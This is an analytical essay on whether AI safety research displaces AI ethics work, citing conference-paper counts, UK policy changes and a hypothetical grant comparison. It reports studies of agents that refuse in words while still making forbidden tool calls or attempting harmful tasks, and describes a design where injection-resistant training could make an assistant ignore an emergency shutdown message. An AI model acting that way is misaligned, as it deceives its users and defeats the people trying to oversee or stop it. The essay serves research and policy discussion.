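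These results concern the effect of five more headlines. By February 2024, when the first study took place, the control group had already had plenty of chances to hear about extinction. Ratings also leave out the scarcity that critics care about. A person can rate two dangers 8 out of 10 each, but a foundation has limited money and a parliament has limited time for bills. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

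The evidence about institutions is weaker. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the experiment counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulatory attention and institutions' agendas. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported for institutions as well, since politicians and companies have kept working on current harms. But it relies heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, written when any effect on budgets and laws would have had little time to appear.

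*Whose Safety?* (Silva with Serena Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and their yearly number rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety therefore didn't grow by taking space from ethics overall, although at the machine-learning and language conferences alone the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. These counts can't show how fast ethics would have grown without competition from safety.

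### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva and Oduro argue that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity, and that AI safety inherits this habit. They say the field therefore treats a threat that would reach him as a catastrophe but harm to Black communities as bias.

Some prominent people rank these harms openly. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Most companies' safety frameworks make a similar distinction by setting no threshold at which discrimination would require the company to act, though Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

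In the study's sample, 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the study classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a problem of frontier safety, so a paper on racist chatbots would rarely have counted as a safety paper. The papers' vocabulary is better evidence, because the study recorded it separately from their field. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. The study covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed race wherever it came up later in a paper.

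The numbers support their claim that safety research overlooks Black communities, but give less support to their explanation that researchers were preoccupied with catastrophes. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers at these conferences are about deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and such a preoccupation should have produced many more. Nearly three quarters are about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, which are general methods. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts, so most safety papers had no occasion to name any community.

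A common reply to the objection is that extinction would kill everyone, including the people Silva and Oduro want to protect. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has said that once humanity is extinct, all these other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it justifies putting extinction first only if extinction is likely enough, and preventable enough, to outweigh harms that are certain. Broadening the field, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, would not settle whether it is.

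### What people miss when the fields work apart

There seems to be no well-documented case of two fields studying the same failure without knowing it, which would be the most obvious waste. The closest case is research on models that refuse in words and then act anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira describe several earlier studies of this mismatch. One measured "word-deed inconsistency" in text alone. Another found that a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model had refused the same requests in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira call their own measure GAP, and Gupta and colleagues later called a related one "conditioned divergence". The different names make the literature harder to search, but the later researchers knew and cited the earlier work.

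Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm racialised users, especially people who write in African American English. These papers describe failures of safety measures but were published as ethics research. A safety researcher who searched only for safety papers could miss them, even though some appeared at conferences where safety researchers also publish.

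The best-documented harm comes from defences that cover a model's words but not its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks in which the overwhelming majority tested only text and none scored refusals and tool calls together. In their own experiments, models told to check that every action was authorised still refused in words while making a forbidden call in 219 runs. If that count is out of all the roughly 4,500 runs with harmful requests and these instructions, the rate was about 5%.

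They also tested the reverse, a defence that covers the tools but not the model. Software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data reduced leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. An engineer protecting patient records could reasonably count this as a success. Someone who works on loss of control would be more interested in the attempts, because a more capable model might eventually find a call that the software doesn't block.

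It is harder to show that the separation between fields keeps theorists from seeing evidence from deployed agents, because hardly anyone outside the companies sees it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance and persuasion. Only developers have the usage logs, incident reports and internal test results. Anthropic has a privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, but according to the study it covered people using the company's own app and not businesses that build products on its models. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers drew on deployed systems.

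There is no documented case of a theorist defending an argument that a company's records would have refuted, though such a case would be hard to find while the records stay private. Merging the fields would not give outside researchers access to those records. Outside researchers could study the Hugging Face break-in closely because OpenAI let them see the transcripts.

Present and future risks compete more clearly in policy. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute instead left a present problem, bias, outside the institute's work. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that the focus had been on security from the start, according to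 Fortune (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, presented the change as a division of labour. In the statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that his department deals with bias "in other places", such as a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This could work well, because auditing hiring software takes different skills from testing whether a model can help to make a weapon. But the other places would need enough money and enough access to the leading companies' models, and Kyle's statement gives no figures for either. The statement emphasises crime and national security, so it doesn't suggest that fear of extinction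 caused the change.

### One grant and two applicants

The UK Government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the renamed institute's first grant fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. The fund covers protection for critical industries, misuse of AI, and oversight and control of highly capable systems. Such a fund could easily receive one application for a prompt-injection defence and another for research on supervising superhuman systems, and have money for only one.

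Suppose prompt injection costs the users of email assistants £50 million a year. The first project has a 50% chance of reducing these losses by 2% for two years, until attackers adapt. Suppose also that the funder values avoiding a catastrophe at £1,000 trillion. One adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks the second project would prevent one in ten million of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Another adviser puts these figures at 1% and one in a billion. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the advisers is not unusual for this subject.

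| | Prompt-injection defence | Supervision research, first adviser | Supervision research, second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | £50 million a year | £1,000 trillion | £1,000 trillion |
| Chance of the harm without the project | Already happening | 10% | 1% |
| Effect of the project | 50% chance of a 2% cut for two years | Prevents 1 case in 10 million | Prevents 1 case in a billion |
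| Expected harm prevented | £1 million | £10 million | £10,000 |

The first adviser values the supervision research at ten times as much as the defence, and the second values it at a hundredth as much. If the funder gives both advisers equal weight, the research is valued at about £5 million and ranks well above the defence. But neither adviser believes that figure, and nearly all of it comes from the first adviser's estimates. A published ranking would show the supervision research in first place without showing that the result depended on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss.

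The ranking also leaves out how much the funder could learn from each grant. After a year, the funder could test the defended assistants with new injections and count how many succeed. If the defence works, a second grant of the same size might bring it to another group of users and prevent £2 million of harm. If it fails, the funder can spend that money on something else. The supervision team could run a sandwiching test, but a good result would not show that its method works when no expert can check the answers. The funder might then renew a grant for a method that will fail in those cases, which is Krueger's first confusion.

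An email company might also pay for the defence itself, because it loses customers if its assistant leaks their invoices. If there is an 80% chance that a company would produce the same defence just as soon without the grant, the grant prevents only £200,000 of expected harm, which is about what it costs. Research on supervising superhuman systems has fewer customers today, although companies that expect to build such systems have some reason to fund it.

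The funder could avoid comparing the two projects directly by setting up separate budgets for agent safety and superintelligence, but someone would still have to choose the size of each budget, and that choice depends on the same judgements about probability and scale. Even an equal split relies on them, because it is right only if the next pound does about as much good in one budget as in the other.

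Panels with separate budgets can also overlook projects that help with both problems, such as a system that requires a person's approval before an assistant sends mail. Suppose each panel scores this project at 6 points for its own problem and a specialist project at 8. If each panel can fund one project, both choose their specialist project, for a total of 16 points. A single funder with two grants, considering both problems, would choose the shared project (12 points) and one specialist project (8), for a total of 20.

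The two panels might fund projects that conflict. One way to resist prompt injection is to train an assistant to ignore every order that doesn't arrive through a verified channel. If that channel fails during an emergency, an engineer might try to stop the assistant by typing a message somewhere else, and the assistant would ignore it. The agent-safety panel could fund this training without asking anyone who works on shutdown to review it.
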